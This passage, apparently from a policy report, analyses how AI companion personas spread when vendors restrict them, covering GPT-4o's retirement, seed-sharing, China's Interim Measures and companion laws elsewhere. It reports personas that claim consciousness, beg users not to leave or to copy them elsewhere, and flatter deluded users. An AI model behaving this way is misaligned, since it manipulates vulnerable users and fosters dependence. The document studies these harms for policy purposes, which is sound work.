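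Some form of GPT-4o will therefore have remained in the API for 11 months after most people lost it in ChatGPT. OpenAI says business and education customers also kept it until 3 April 2026 inside custom versions of ChatGPT. Some developers may still have access after January 2027, since OpenAI sometimes lets them pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date.

At least one service relied openly on this access. gpt4oll tells customers that GPT-4o is still available through OpenAI's API and that its product is "built around that access path". For $4 a month, users can connect their own OpenAI account, and they pay OpenAI separately for usage. Another service, just4o.chat, appears to have opened in November 2025. Its import tool has a box marked "ChatGPT Clone", and its terms refer to "older GPT-4o checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Since OpenAI keeps the weights private, the service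 presumably reached those versions through the API, but Futurism did not confirm this.

These services may not have given users the companion they remembered. Fans preferred chatgpt-4o-latest, a more talkative version, and found the remaining GPT-4o dull by comparison, according to a *Wired* report summarised in The Hans India's *Users mourn the loss of their ‘romantic’ companion*. OpenAI shut down chatgpt-4o-latest four days after it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. So someone who joined gpt4oll in March could use a model called GPT-4o and still find that Moss sounded wrong.

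An 11-month gap would be a serious weakness if a company were retiring a model as a safeguard. OpenAI did not give safety as its reason for retiring GPT-4o, and many developers used the model for work unrelated to companions. Still, OpenAI could have closed this route without any rival's agreement, either by ending all access on one date or by keeping the API open and requiring companion services to provide crisis help and age checks.

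The dates also show that OpenAI's notice policy protects developers more than ChatGPT users. OpenAI promises at least six months' warning for generally available models, so that developers can test a replacement, unless safety or compliance requires faster action. The last GPT-4o versions get only three months, and OpenAI's list gives no reason. People who talked to GPT-4o in ChatGPT got 15 days, although Altman had earlier made clear that he would announce any removal months ahead, according to Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT users fear GPT-4o will soon be removed*.

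Some of the developers were attached users too. In *Feedback on Deprecation of ChatGPT-4o Feb 17, 2026 API Endpoint*, one person described separate relationships with chatgpt-4o-latest, GPT-4o mini and GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI set shutdown dates for all three within 11 months of one another.

#### Payment firms and hosting sites

A payment firm can harm a service that depends on subscriptions without understanding its technology. In December 2020 Visa and Mastercard stopped handling payments on Pornhub because of unlawful videos, and within days the site removed everything that unverified users had uploaded. A paid companion service could face similar pressure to check ages. But payment firms have most reason to act over illegal or sexual material that might damage their reputation, and a persona that slowly encourages a delusion may involve neither. A service can also switch to advertising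 or cryptocurrency, or stop charging, and card companies have no influence over Ruth if she runs Moss at home.

Hosting sites are the main control point for models that people run at home. In 2022 Hugging Face, the best-known host, disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber trained on posts from an abusive online forum. People who already had the model could keep it, but anyone else had to find another source. A host could do the same to a model that someone had trained to claim consciousness and beg users not to leave. It would have much weaker grounds for removing a general model such as Llama, which can play the same persona but which most people download for other purposes.

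Some material is also too small to need a specialised host. Futurism found GPT-4o users sharing tips for making Claude and Grok imitate it, and some had published "training kits" for retraining other models to match its personality. A seed is only a few paragraphs long, so if a hosting site removed one, a user could post it in a forum comment.

### Common tests with published results

Published tests could change the incentives in the two-vendor game. A vendor that knows its model did badly would find it harder to argue in court that it had not foreseen the harm, so the expected cost of permitting would rise. Vendors that restrict because their rivals do could also check whether those rivals still restrict.

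The cross-vendor tests described earlier show that models differ widely, but the rankings depend on the model version, the length of the conversation and what the researchers measure. A shared test would have to settle these in advance. Testers should run it on the public app as well as the API, load the same persona both as a short file and as a long history, and repeat the test after each major update. They should keep some conversations secret, because vendors could otherwise train their models to pass.

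*AI Companions Decoded* (2025) presents risk assessments of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other services by the non-profit Common Sense Media and a mental health laboratory at Stanford. The testers easily got around age limits and Character.AI's protections for teenagers. The companions routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, even where the service displayed a disclaimer. Common Sense Media rated the whole category unacceptable for minors. This helps parents, but a vendor that improves its model gets no credit if every service receives the same rating.

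In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree, including with simulated users who had delusions. The companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models for these tests, so the results are weak evidence of what an ordinary ChatGPT user would have encountered. Two companies can arrange such an exchange fairly easily because each gets something in return. A companion service with no laboratory of its own has less to offer, so someone would have to test it without its help.

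The Frontier Model Forum, an existing industry body, could run a wider programme. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023 to work on the safety of the most advanced models, and in 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. It has concentrated on dangers such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, but it could add harmful personas. However, no companion service was among its founders, and a programme limited to its members would miss many of the services and models that restricted users move to.

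### Exchanging known seeds

Companies could share the seeds they find, so that a text one of them had blocked would not work elsewhere. They already do something similar with images of child sexual abuse. After an analyst confirms that an image is abusive, a program computes a short code from it, called a hash. Other companies compare this hash with those of new uploads, without sharing the image itself. The best-known systems still recognise an image after someone has resized it. Possessing the image is a crime in most countries whatever the user intends, so a match nearly always justifies the same response.

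Text is much harder to match. If Ruth changes one comma in a seed, an ordinary hash of it changes completely, and a chatbot can reword or translate the whole text in seconds. A company could compare meanings instead, using a model to turn each text into a list of numbers and measuring how close two lists are. This would catch many reworded seeds, but also a novelist's passage about an awakened robot, a research paper on Spiral Personas and a message from a father asking about a strange text he found on his daughter's laptop.

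Seeds are probably rare, so even an accurate filter would raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 in 10,000 conversations contains a seed, and a filter detects 90% of these while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. In 10 million conversations, it would find 900 of the 1,000 seeds and wrongly flag about 10,000 other conversations, so about 8% of its alarms would be correct. A company that closed accounts on this evidence would mostly punish people whose conversations contained no seed. It could reasonably take a milder step, such as reminding the model not to claim that it is conscious, which would hardly trouble the father.

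Companies should also keep spores out of any exchange. A public seed contains little about the person who posts it, but Ruth's file on Moss mentions her sister and perhaps her patients. Sharing a hash instead of the file would not fully protect her, because another company that held the same text could match it and learn that both accounts were hers.

The most useful way to share seeds may be as a test set. Before releasing a model, each company could run it on hundreds of known seeds and reworded versions of them, then retrain it if it adopted the personas too readily. Nobody would have to scan users' conversations, and a false alarm would waste only a researcher's time. If the seeds were dated, researchers could also use them to check whether personas become milder as they spread. Companies would need to restrict access to the collection, because a list of the most effective seeds would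 help anyone who wanted to spread them.

A model that rejected every known seed could still start Spiral Personas unprompted, which is how most of them begin, according to Lopez (2026).

### Rules for romantic and "awakened" personas

Vendors could instead agree on how a persona may behave. A ban on romance would be the simplest rule to state, but most of the r/MyBoyfriendIsAI posts that described a clear effect reported a benefit. A ban would also miss a persona like Anima, which gave Lee a false picture of the world and would have been dangerous even without romance.

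A narrower rule could cover particular acts. It would let a persona flirt, tease or miss someone in a story, but not tell a user that deletion will make it suffer, discourage them from leaving or ask them to copy it to another service. The persona would have to drop the role if the user seemed to be losing touch with reality or was thinking of suicide. A tester could check most of these points in a transcript, whereas people might disagree about whether a relationship is unhealthy.

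Fiction makes the rule harder to apply. A user can ask for a story about a conscious machine, and one of the Qwen models reasoned from such a request to a persona that was alive "within the story". The rule would therefore have to depend on both the words in the story and whether the user appears to believe it. Vendors could agree on this in principle and still train their models to judge it very differently.

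Common Sense Media proposes a stricter rule for children, with no social companions for anyone under 18 and age checks that go beyond asking users how old they are. Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors and its new age-check tool closely match both proposals. The company was already facing several lawsuits, so its decision is weak evidence that a voluntary standard can work by itself. For adults, the group asks only that outsiders scrutinise services for manipulation and emotional dependence, and it doesn't specify how much dependence should lead a company to step in.

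Professional bodies could help set a norm. In November 2025 the American Psychological Association issued a health advisory on chatbots and wellness apps that warned against using them in place of a qualified professional and called for measures to prevent unhealthy dependence. Such advisories are not binding, but they can influence courts and insurers when they consider what a careful company would have done, and that would raise the expected cost of permitting these personas.

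### Retirement practice

Companies compete much less over how they retire a companion, so a norm for retirement may be the easiest to share. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 Altman said relationships with chatbots were "no longer an abstract concept" and something to worry about more. He did not directly mention GPT-4o's retirement, although protests about it were filling the chat of the programme he was speaking on.

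Do and colleagues compared disruptions that included five new limits on the kinds of conversation allowed, none of which came with adequate notice. A company may withhold notice because it fears giving users time to move a harmful persona elsewhere, or because it thinks a danger is too urgent to wait. Users who discover a new limit in the middle of a conversation can still leave, but without any of the help that a planned change could include. Some Chai users learned of new limits this way and later found the company's explanation in Reddit comments.

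A shared standard could have four parts.

- Notice would tell users what will change and when. Three months would match the shortest warning that OpenAI gave API developers for GPT-4o. A company could shorten the period for an urgent danger if it explained why.
- Export would let users keep their conversations. Inflection, the maker of an assistant called Pi, provided a tool for this when it turned to business customers.
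- A farewell would give users a last conversation that they know is the last. The company should test the persona beforehand, since a companion that begged to be moved would make matters worse.
- Referral would direct people to crisis lines, professional help or human support groups, and would continue after the companion had gone.

Companies have offered parts of this, but it is harder to find one that combined them. Soulmate gave notice but no export. Embodied, the maker of the children's robot Moxie, gave notice of its closure and introduced OpenMoxie, a community project meant to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's servers. For a lonely child, this was probably better than a robot that suddenly stopped talking. A company that retired a persona because it was harmful could not sensibly offer a way to keep it running, and would have to rely more on the farewell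 and the referral.

Export raises the conflict described earlier, because the file that preserves Ruth's memories also helps her rebuild Moss. A company could provide the conversations in a readable form without a ready-made description of the persona, but this would delay a determined user by perhaps an evening.

### Competition law and small vendors

If OpenAI and Google agreed that neither would offer romantic companions, customers might reasonably call it a cartel. Competition law in the United States and the European Union limits agreements between rivals that restrict what they sell, and citing safety doesn't automatically excuse them. The two-vendor game shows why regulators might worry. Each vendor's payoff rises from 2 to 3, but the payoffs don't include users, who might have preferred to keep their companions.

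Vendors can reduce this risk by sharing information while each company makes its own decisions. They could publish test results, use the same collection of seeds and promise similar notice periods without agreeing on which personas to sell. An independent body should run the programme, open it to any company and keep prices and customer lists out of it. Leaving decisions to each company weakens coordination, since a vendor can join the tests, do badly and change nothing, but it would then have to explain the published result to customers and possibly to a court.

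A related problem with control points is that the supplier may compete with the services it restricts. Ex-Human sued Apple in April 2026 after Apple removed its apps with a notice that mentioned only "dishonest or fraudulent activity". Ex-Human alleges that Apple wanted to protect its own image generator, Image Playground. AppleInsider considers that motive far-fetched and thinks the removal more likely followed a critical press report about Ex-Human. OpenAI could also face suspicion, because it cut off Janitor AI over sexual content in 2023 and decided two years later to allow erotica in its own chatbot. This does not prove that OpenAI wanted to remove a competitor, but a supplier could answer such suspicions more easily if it had published its rule in advance, applied it to its own products, and given the service detailed reasons and a chance to appeal.

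Small vendors object that large ones can afford tests, age checks and trained staff, but a company with three employees cannot. Common standards might then leave users with fewer services to choose from, all run by the companies that wrote the standards. A free, shared test set would partly address this objection, since running a few hundred scripted conversations costs far less than designing them. Companies could also start with cheap measures, such as telling users where to find help, which Soulmate could have done for almost nothing.

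Exempting small services altogether would defeat the standard's purpose, because a user who leaves ChatGPT over a restriction may well go to a small service that exists to avoid it. A small service can also become large before a standards body next meets, as Janitor AI's first 17 days showed. It would make more sense to apply the standard to any service that offers a continuing companion and to let API providers run the tests for their smaller customers. OpenAI could do this for gpt4oll while the service still depends on its API. A service that has downloaded an open-weight model and takes payment in cryptocurrency would take part only if it chose to.

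## Laws that bind every provider in a country

A law can bind services that would never join a voluntary standard. In the two-vendor game, a large enough penalty makes restricting the better choice for both vendors, without either having to trust the other. Someone who leaves ChatGPT over a restriction then finds the same restriction at its domestic rivals, so they gain less by switching.

Even when a law binds every provider in a country, users can still visit a website run from another country, connect their own program to a vendor's API, or download a model. A common rule may therefore reduce how many people move but send the rest to places that are harder to reach. China tried such a rule on a large scale in July 2026.

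### What China's Interim Measures require

Five Chinese government agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the rules took effect on 15 July. According to *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese translation of all 32 articles by the law firm シティユーワ法律事務所, they apply to services that offer the public in China continuing emotional interaction by imitating a person's character, thinking and way of communicating. Customer service, work assistants, education and similar services are exempt only if they don't involve such interaction. An assistant that rewrites Ruth's CV would be exempt, but the same assistant might not be when it plays Moss every evening.

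When the government published a draft in December 2025, Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought that much would depend on whether it covered only companions or virtually all chatbots. *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评*, by two lawyers (贾 and 龙, 2026), quotes the draft's definition, which covered emotional interaction of any length. The final version covers only continuing interaction, so a single sympathetic reply no longer brings a chatbot under the rules, but a general assistant with a memory and regular users may still qualify.

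The Measures forbid providers to accommodate users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not make it a goal of the service to addict users or replace their social contact. If a provider notices signs of excessive dependence, it must prominently remind the user that a machine is writing the replies. Providers must also give users a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. When a user asks to leave, the service must let them go at once and may not prolong the conversation to keep them. This rule seems to cover a persona that begs its user to stay.

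The rules on self-harm require more than showing a helpline number. Providers must ask users for information such as their age and the details of a guardian or emergency contact. When a user shows extreme distress, the chatbot must respond calmly and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly call the guardian or emergency contact.

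According to CGTN (2026), nobody under 18 may have a virtual partner or relative, and children under 14 need a parent's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must take effective steps to identify minors and switch them to a special mode with time limits. Parents must be able to block particular characters and limit spending.

Users also gain a right to copy and delete their chat histories, so the law that restricts personas also gives people the material they need to rebuild one elsewhere. The copy doesn't have to be in a format that another service can read, and a provider generally can't pass conversations to a third party without explicit consent. A company that ends a service has to announce this in advance if it can, but the Measures set no minimum notice period.

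Providers must assess a service's safety when they launch it, so even small services need an assessment. They must assess it again when new technology changes it substantially and when it reaches a million registered or 100,000 monthly users. App stores must check that apps have complied, and refuse, suspend or remove those that break the rules.

The Measures' own fines are small. Regulators can fine a provider 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, and up to 200,000 yuan (roughly $30,000) if someone's life or health suffers. Other laws may carry heavier penalties. Regulators can also suspend new registrations or order the service to stop, which would matter far more than the fine to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

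### Two assistants withdrew and companion apps stayed open

On 3 July, TikTok's owner ByteDance announced that it would remove "agents" from its general assistant, Doubao, on 15 July. These were characters that users had written, each with its own role, tone and memory, according to IT之家's *豆包智能体将于7月15日下线，官方建议提前完成备份* (2026). Alibaba announced a similar withdrawal for its assistant, Qianwen, at about the same time. Doubao had 345 million monthly users and Qianwen 166 million, according to 虎嗅网's *字节阿里旗下豆包千问下架智能体 用户虚拟伴侣面临断连* (2026). These figures count everyone who used the apps, not only people who had a companion.

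Services that specialised in companions and role-play did not withdraw. The table uses the notices and press reports that Yuan and colleagues collected alongside their study of RedNote.

| Service | What changed | Access to old conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Yuanbao (Tencent) | Removed agents on 30 June | Users had to save them beforehand |
| Doubao (ByteDance) | Removed agents on 15 July | Users could view and save them until 15 October |
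| Qianwen (Alibaba) | Removed agents by 15 July, with an earlier date of 10 July in one notice for human-like and user-written ones | Ended with the removal |
| Maoxiang (ByteDance) | Added two-hour reminders and blocks for minors | Service continued |
| Xingye | Asked for a guardian's details in its mode for minors, offered them fewer characters and closed it from 22:00 to 06:00 | Service continued |
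| Zhumengdao | Announced stronger protection for minors, clearer AI labels and a review of existing content | Service continued |

Doubao gave users 12 days' notice, slightly less than the 15 days OpenAI gave before it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Doubao advised users to save conversations as screenshots or shared text. Some had tens of thousands of messages to save by hand. One student who had been bullied at school had been talking for more than 200 days to a character she had created.

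The notice also told users that they could create new agents in Maoxiang, ByteDance's separate companion app. 虎嗅網's summary describes this as a partial transfer of data. However, *豆包、千問15日下線「智能體」 陸「人工智能管理法」同日上路* (蔡, 2026) quotes the notice as mentioning only the creation of new characters, not the transfer of old ones.

The rule therefore did not stop users from moving between domestic services. After it, users moved from general assistants to specialised companion apps, as ByteDance had recommended. The Measures still protected people who moved to Maoxiang, unlike those who go from ChatGPT to an unregulated rival. But Maoxiang is built around characters, so someone who had talked to a companion between other tasks in Doubao might now spend more time with one.

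### Why Doubao and Qianwen closed their agents

The Measures do not ban companions for adults, and several services continued to offer them. Doubao attributed its decision only to a "product function adjustment". Outside observers suggested two further reasons.

The first was legal risk. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI擬人化互動新規15日上路 豆包、千問AI代理同日下線* reports that, according to someone who works on content safety for AI products, several platforms had closed the feature because they had not finished assessing it under the new rules. Users could also turn an agent made for work into a companion by how they talked to it. Lawyers cited by 虎嗅网 thought it risky to run ordinary tools and emotional companions in one app, since each needed different controls. They considered moving companions to Maoxiang the safest arrangement for ByteDance.

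Cost was the other suggested reason. Casual conversations with characters use a lot of computing power and bring in little money, and Alibaba had begun to offer Qianwen's agent features to businesses. A small legal risk would have been enough to make a company drop a feature already losing money.

Regulators had also become more active. Shanghai's internet regulator said on 26 June that it had removed more than 14,000 agents. 聯合新聞網's *陸AI代理違規 官方大整頓 市場解讀商業化變現困境也是調整原因* reports that the campaign began before the Measures took effect and concentrated on agents for gambling and for making nude images. The figure therefore does not measure enforcement of the companion rules. 星岛头条's *AI拟人化管理办法7.15实施 豆包及通义千问同日下线智能体功能* (2026) reports that the regulator had also briefed nearly 100 platforms on age checks and emotional dependence. This activity may have made the new rules seem more urgent than the size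 of their fines suggests.

If legal risk did contribute, users lost companions that the law would have allowed. Lawmakers who want to limit displacement therefore have to consider both what a rule requires and how large companies will react if its boundary is unclear. A company can remove an entire feature more easily than it can decide which of its millions of characters are emotional companions.

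### What users did after the withdrawals

Yuan and colleagues searched RedNote for posts from 10 April to 10 August 2026. They found 4,035 posts with images, and a language model marked 1,556 of them as relevant. They sampled 120 of these from before, during and after the shutdown, but 31 had disappeared by the time the researchers collected the comments. They analysed the remaining 89 posts, along with 1,425 comments and 2,005 replies.

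Some users moved their companions to other services, while others rebuilt them through APIs or on their own machines. Some kept their old accounts and waited for the companion to come back, occasionally while talking to a copy elsewhere. Others gave up and deleted the app, cancelled a subscription or said goodbye, and some of them began talking to other people's characters.

Users often judged the new version to be a different companion. The study paraphrases their accounts to protect them. One person's companion no longer seemed to know their shared past and began to mention events that had never happened. Another's still used loving words, but they felt cold. A third user said the move was like losing a lover for the second time. But some moves went well. One user could still talk naturally with a companion that remembered details of earlier conversations, and another, who had rebuilt the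 character and its memories in a new setting, felt that the companion had returned.

Users also disagreed about whether to move at all. Some suspected that ByteDance had closed Doubao's agents to send people to a product that made more money, and called those who went to Maoxiang "traitors". They proposed a boycott and a wave of bad reviews. Maoxiang users objected that this would hurt people who were just as attached to their own characters. Such disputes could affect where people go, since users who think it disloyal to join Maoxiang may choose an API or a model they run at home, or wait for ByteDance to reopen Doubao's agents.

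Many objections were to the withdrawal rather than to regulation in general. Users suggested age checks, time reminders and limits on particular functions, and one said that identity checks or reasonable charges would have been acceptable if existing relationships could continue. These users might have stayed if they had faced only the Measures' actual requirements. A study of Xingye and Maoxiang, where adults faced new safeguards but could keep their companions, would better test whether the requirements themselves drive people away.

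The RedNote study does not estimate how many users chose each course. Its sample came from one social network, excluded videos and missed anyone who never posted. Coverage is weakest after the shutdown, when 14 of the 34 posts in the sample disappeared, so the study may miss much of how people adapted. It also does not show that the Measures caused any particular withdrawal. Yuan and colleagues compared the reasons users and companies gave, but had no evidence from inside the companies.

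Data collection also ended two months before Doubao's deadline for saving conversations. After that deadline, anyone who hoped to rebuild a companion but had saved nothing no longer had the easiest source of text.

### Companion laws elsewhere

New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act restricts certain uses of AI in general. Australia's industry codes, which its online safety regulator eSafety can enforce, are meant to keep children away from harmful material. Their rules on AI companions came into force in March 2026.

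The table describes each law as first adopted, so later amendments may have changed some details.

| Law | Who has to comply | Main duties | Penalties | General assistants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Anyone who provides a covered service to the public in China | Avoid inducing dependence; intervene over suicide risk; offer minors no virtual partners or relatives | Up to 200,000 yuan, or an order to stop the service | Covered if they offer continuing emotional interaction |
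| California's SB 243 | Anyone who makes a companion platform available to a user in the state | Follow a published procedure on suicide and self-harm; remind known minors to take a break every three hours and protect them from sexual content | Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Probably covered if they can sustain a relationship, but not bots used only for work or customer service |
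| New York's companion law | Anyone who operates or provides a companion for a user in the state | Try to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users of all ages every three hours that they aren't talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day | Uncertain, because a companion must remember users, ask unprompted questions about emotions and sustain personal conversations |
| EU AI Act | Mainly companies that put an AI system on the EU market under their own name | Avoid harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people; tell users that they are talking to AI | Up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the banned practices | Covered |
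| Australia's codes | Online services for people in Australia, including companion chatbots | Check ages where required and keep children from sexual content and material that encourages self-harm or eating disorders | Up to A$49.5 million | Depends on the type of service and its risks |

Of the five laws, only China's Measures directly forbid inducing emotional dependence. The three-hour reminders in California and New York may interrupt a long session, but a company can send them and still make a persona as hard to leave as possible. In the EU, a regulator would have to show that a system manipulated users or exploited a vulnerability, such as their age, and was likely to cause significant harm. That test may not cover an adult who gradually becomes dependent on a kind and honest persona.

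The laws also protect children differently. China prohibits a 16-year-old from having a virtual boyfriend, but California allows one that reminds the user to take breaks and avoids sexual content. A California teenager might not get even those reminders if the provider doesn't know their age. New York's law, as first adopted, has no separate rules for minors. A service that operates everywhere could apply the strictest rule to everyone, or give each user only the protection that local law requires.

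California's law does not specify how companies must close a companion service, a gap that matters in Character.AI's bankruptcy. The service still had about 12 million monthly users but was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, according to *当一家 AI 陪伴公司死去* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 that cites Reuters. The company hopes to complete a sale by early December. If it finds no buyer and closes, users will still be able to export their data, but it has not promised that another company will take over their characters. China's rule on advance notice would help in such a case but would not keep the characters running.

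In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit the effects of AI companions on children. The orders did not require the companies to change their chatbots. In October, Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, demanded similar information from four companion companies, including Character.AI. Such demands can produce evidence about individual services, but they don't measure how many users leave. Also in October, US senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

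### Three hard cases

The laws are easiest to apply when one domestic company runs the model, writes the system prompt and has an account for each user. In each of the three cases below, Ruth could keep Moss without such a company.

#### A foreign website

Most of these laws formally cover foreign services. 贾 and 龙 noted that China's draft did not limit providers to domestic companies, so a foreign service could be covered if it served the public in China. The final version uses the same kind of test. The California and New York laws apply based on where the user is, and the EU AI Act applies to companies outside the EU that put a system on the EU market.

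Foreign companies are much harder to force to comply. If a company has no staff, bank account or other property in the country, a regulator may have no way to collect a fine. App stores can remove its app, and in some countries the authorities can block its website, but people can use a VPN, as many did when pornography sites restricted access by state. A user who wins a case in California may find that the company has closed and reopened under another name.

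Suppliers can move abroad as well. 虎嗅网 reports that Chinese developers of companion apps have increasingly turned to foreign markets, and that Europe and North America account for about 60% of their sales by value. Some teams run many nearly identical apps under different names, so they can easily replace one. Most of the products in this business contain material that China does not allow. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* noted that the draft did not cover products for overseas users, and the final Measures also apply only to services for the public in China.

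A Chinese company could therefore stop offering virtual partners to teenagers in Shanghai and keep offering them to teenagers in Los Angeles. The companies had other reasons to look abroad, including weak revenue at home, so their foreign business does not show that the Measures displaced them. But an evaluation of a national rule that covered only effects inside the country would miss any harm its companies caused abroad.

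#### An interface over someone else's API

A company that sells access to companions through another vendor's API fits most of the legal definitions of who is covered. It fits California's because it makes a companion platform available. Under the EU AI Act, the company is the system's provider if it sells the system under its own name, and the vendor has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model.

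The division is less clear in China, where none of the Measures' 32 articles defines a provider. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) argues that the Measures leave it uncertain whom they regulate, and proposes different duties for direct and indirect providers. That split would suit companion chatbots, because the company that makes the interface deals with the customer and can ask for an age or an emergency contact, while the vendor controls the model.

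Suppose Ruth instead downloads a free interface and connects it to her own API account. Whoever wrote the interface may never know she uses it. The vendor sells her text generation, and she writes Moss's character herself, so nobody is clearly selling her a companion. A regulator might argue that the vendor still provides one, since its model writes every reply. The vendor could answer that most API customers use the same model for work, and that it can't tell from an account whether Moss is a companion, a character in a novel or a test.

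A law could resolve this by requiring API vendors to respond to signs of suicide or delusion whatever interface the user chooses. This would protect Ruth without making a volunteer programmer collect emergency contacts. But vendors would also have to examine private API use more closely, which could give her another reason to download a model.

#### A downloaded model with no operator

When Ruth runs Moss on her own computer, no company can carry out the main duties in these laws. She isn't offering Moss to the public, so the Chinese Measures don't appear to cover her use. The EU AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to personal, non-professional activity.

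Lawmakers could try to place responsibility on the model's developer instead. The EU AI Act exempts free and open-source systems from some rules, but not from its bans on manipulation or its rule that people must know they are talking to AI. A developer that released a ready-made companion designed to manipulate people could therefore break the law even if it charged nothing. The case for holding the developer responsible is much weaker for a general model such as Llama, because the harmful character may come from text that the user or someone else added later.

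The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and allows compensation for medically recognised psychological harm. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, but exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. A volunteer who publishes a model trained to act as a devoted partner may therefore avoid the liability that a company could face for releasing one as part of its business. A company that substantially modifies someone else's model and then supplies it can become liable as its manufacturer.

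In May 2025, a US federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with product-liability claims she had brought against Character.AI after her son's suicide. Character.AI designed and ran the app, had the boy's account and could have changed the characters. A family suing the developer of a model run on a home computer would have a harder case, because they would have to show that the weights were defective when released and that this defect, rather than the persona file or later retraining, caused the harm. The only record of the conversations might also be on the dead person's computer.

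A successful lawsuit couldn't recall existing copies, but it could give the developer a reason to test its next release with spores and long conversations. A court might consider such tests reasonable because the developer can run them without knowing anything about later users. Holding developers responsible for every persona that someone writes would be a much broader rule, and could lead them to stop publishing weights that many people use harmlessly.

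A law could also require hosting sites and app stores to restrict models made for harmful personas, which would most affect people without much technical skill.

### Fewer moves or more distant ones

Supporters of a minimum standard can point out that most people won't go to much trouble to escape it. In the invented case used earlier, one company's safeguard led 20% of users to move, and average harm fell from 1 to 0.77. Now suppose that every domestic service has to adopt the safeguard, so that only 8% move, 75% stay and 17% stop. If harm stays at 0.5 for each person who stays and 0.2 for each who stops, the average for the whole group is

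0.75 × 0.5 + 0.17 × 0.2 + 0.08·hd = 0.409 + 0.08·hd

The common rule does better than the single company's safeguard as long as hd, the average harm to those who move, is below about 4.5. In the original case hd was 2, so the average harm to the people who still move would have to more than double to cancel the gain.

The opposing argument is that when users can no longer avoid the rules by switching to a domestic rival, those who still leave are likely to be the most attached, and they may go to a foreign site without crisis help or to a home model that no company can monitor. Some requirements may encourage them to leave. A user who fears that a conversation about suicide will lead to a call to her parents has a strong reason to have it somewhere else. The RedNote user who was saving money to keep a companion shows that some people will make a considerable effort to keep one.

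This argument is stronger for existing users than for new ones. A student who has never had a companion is unlikely to buy a graphics card to run one, but may well try a character that appears in an app she already uses. A law that binds every provider could therefore prevent many new cases, even if it did little for people who already have a persona. The main exception would be a foreign app that could advertise to new users as easily as a domestic one.

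The two arguments also depend on whether a law changes how a companion behaves or leads companies to remove it. An attached user has little reason to leave over a two-hour reminder, but a strong reason to leave if the character is removed. China's Measures require the reminder, but many users of Doubao and Qianwen lost their characters. A clearer boundary for general assistants and more time to complete the safety assessments might have kept more of those users on services that had to call for help in an emergency.

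Regulators could find out where users go by requiring any company that removes companions to support the kind of independent panel described earlier. After Doubao's users could no longer talk to their characters, they had three months to open the app and save their records. Researchers could have used that time to ask users where they were going, then contacted them again after the records were gone.
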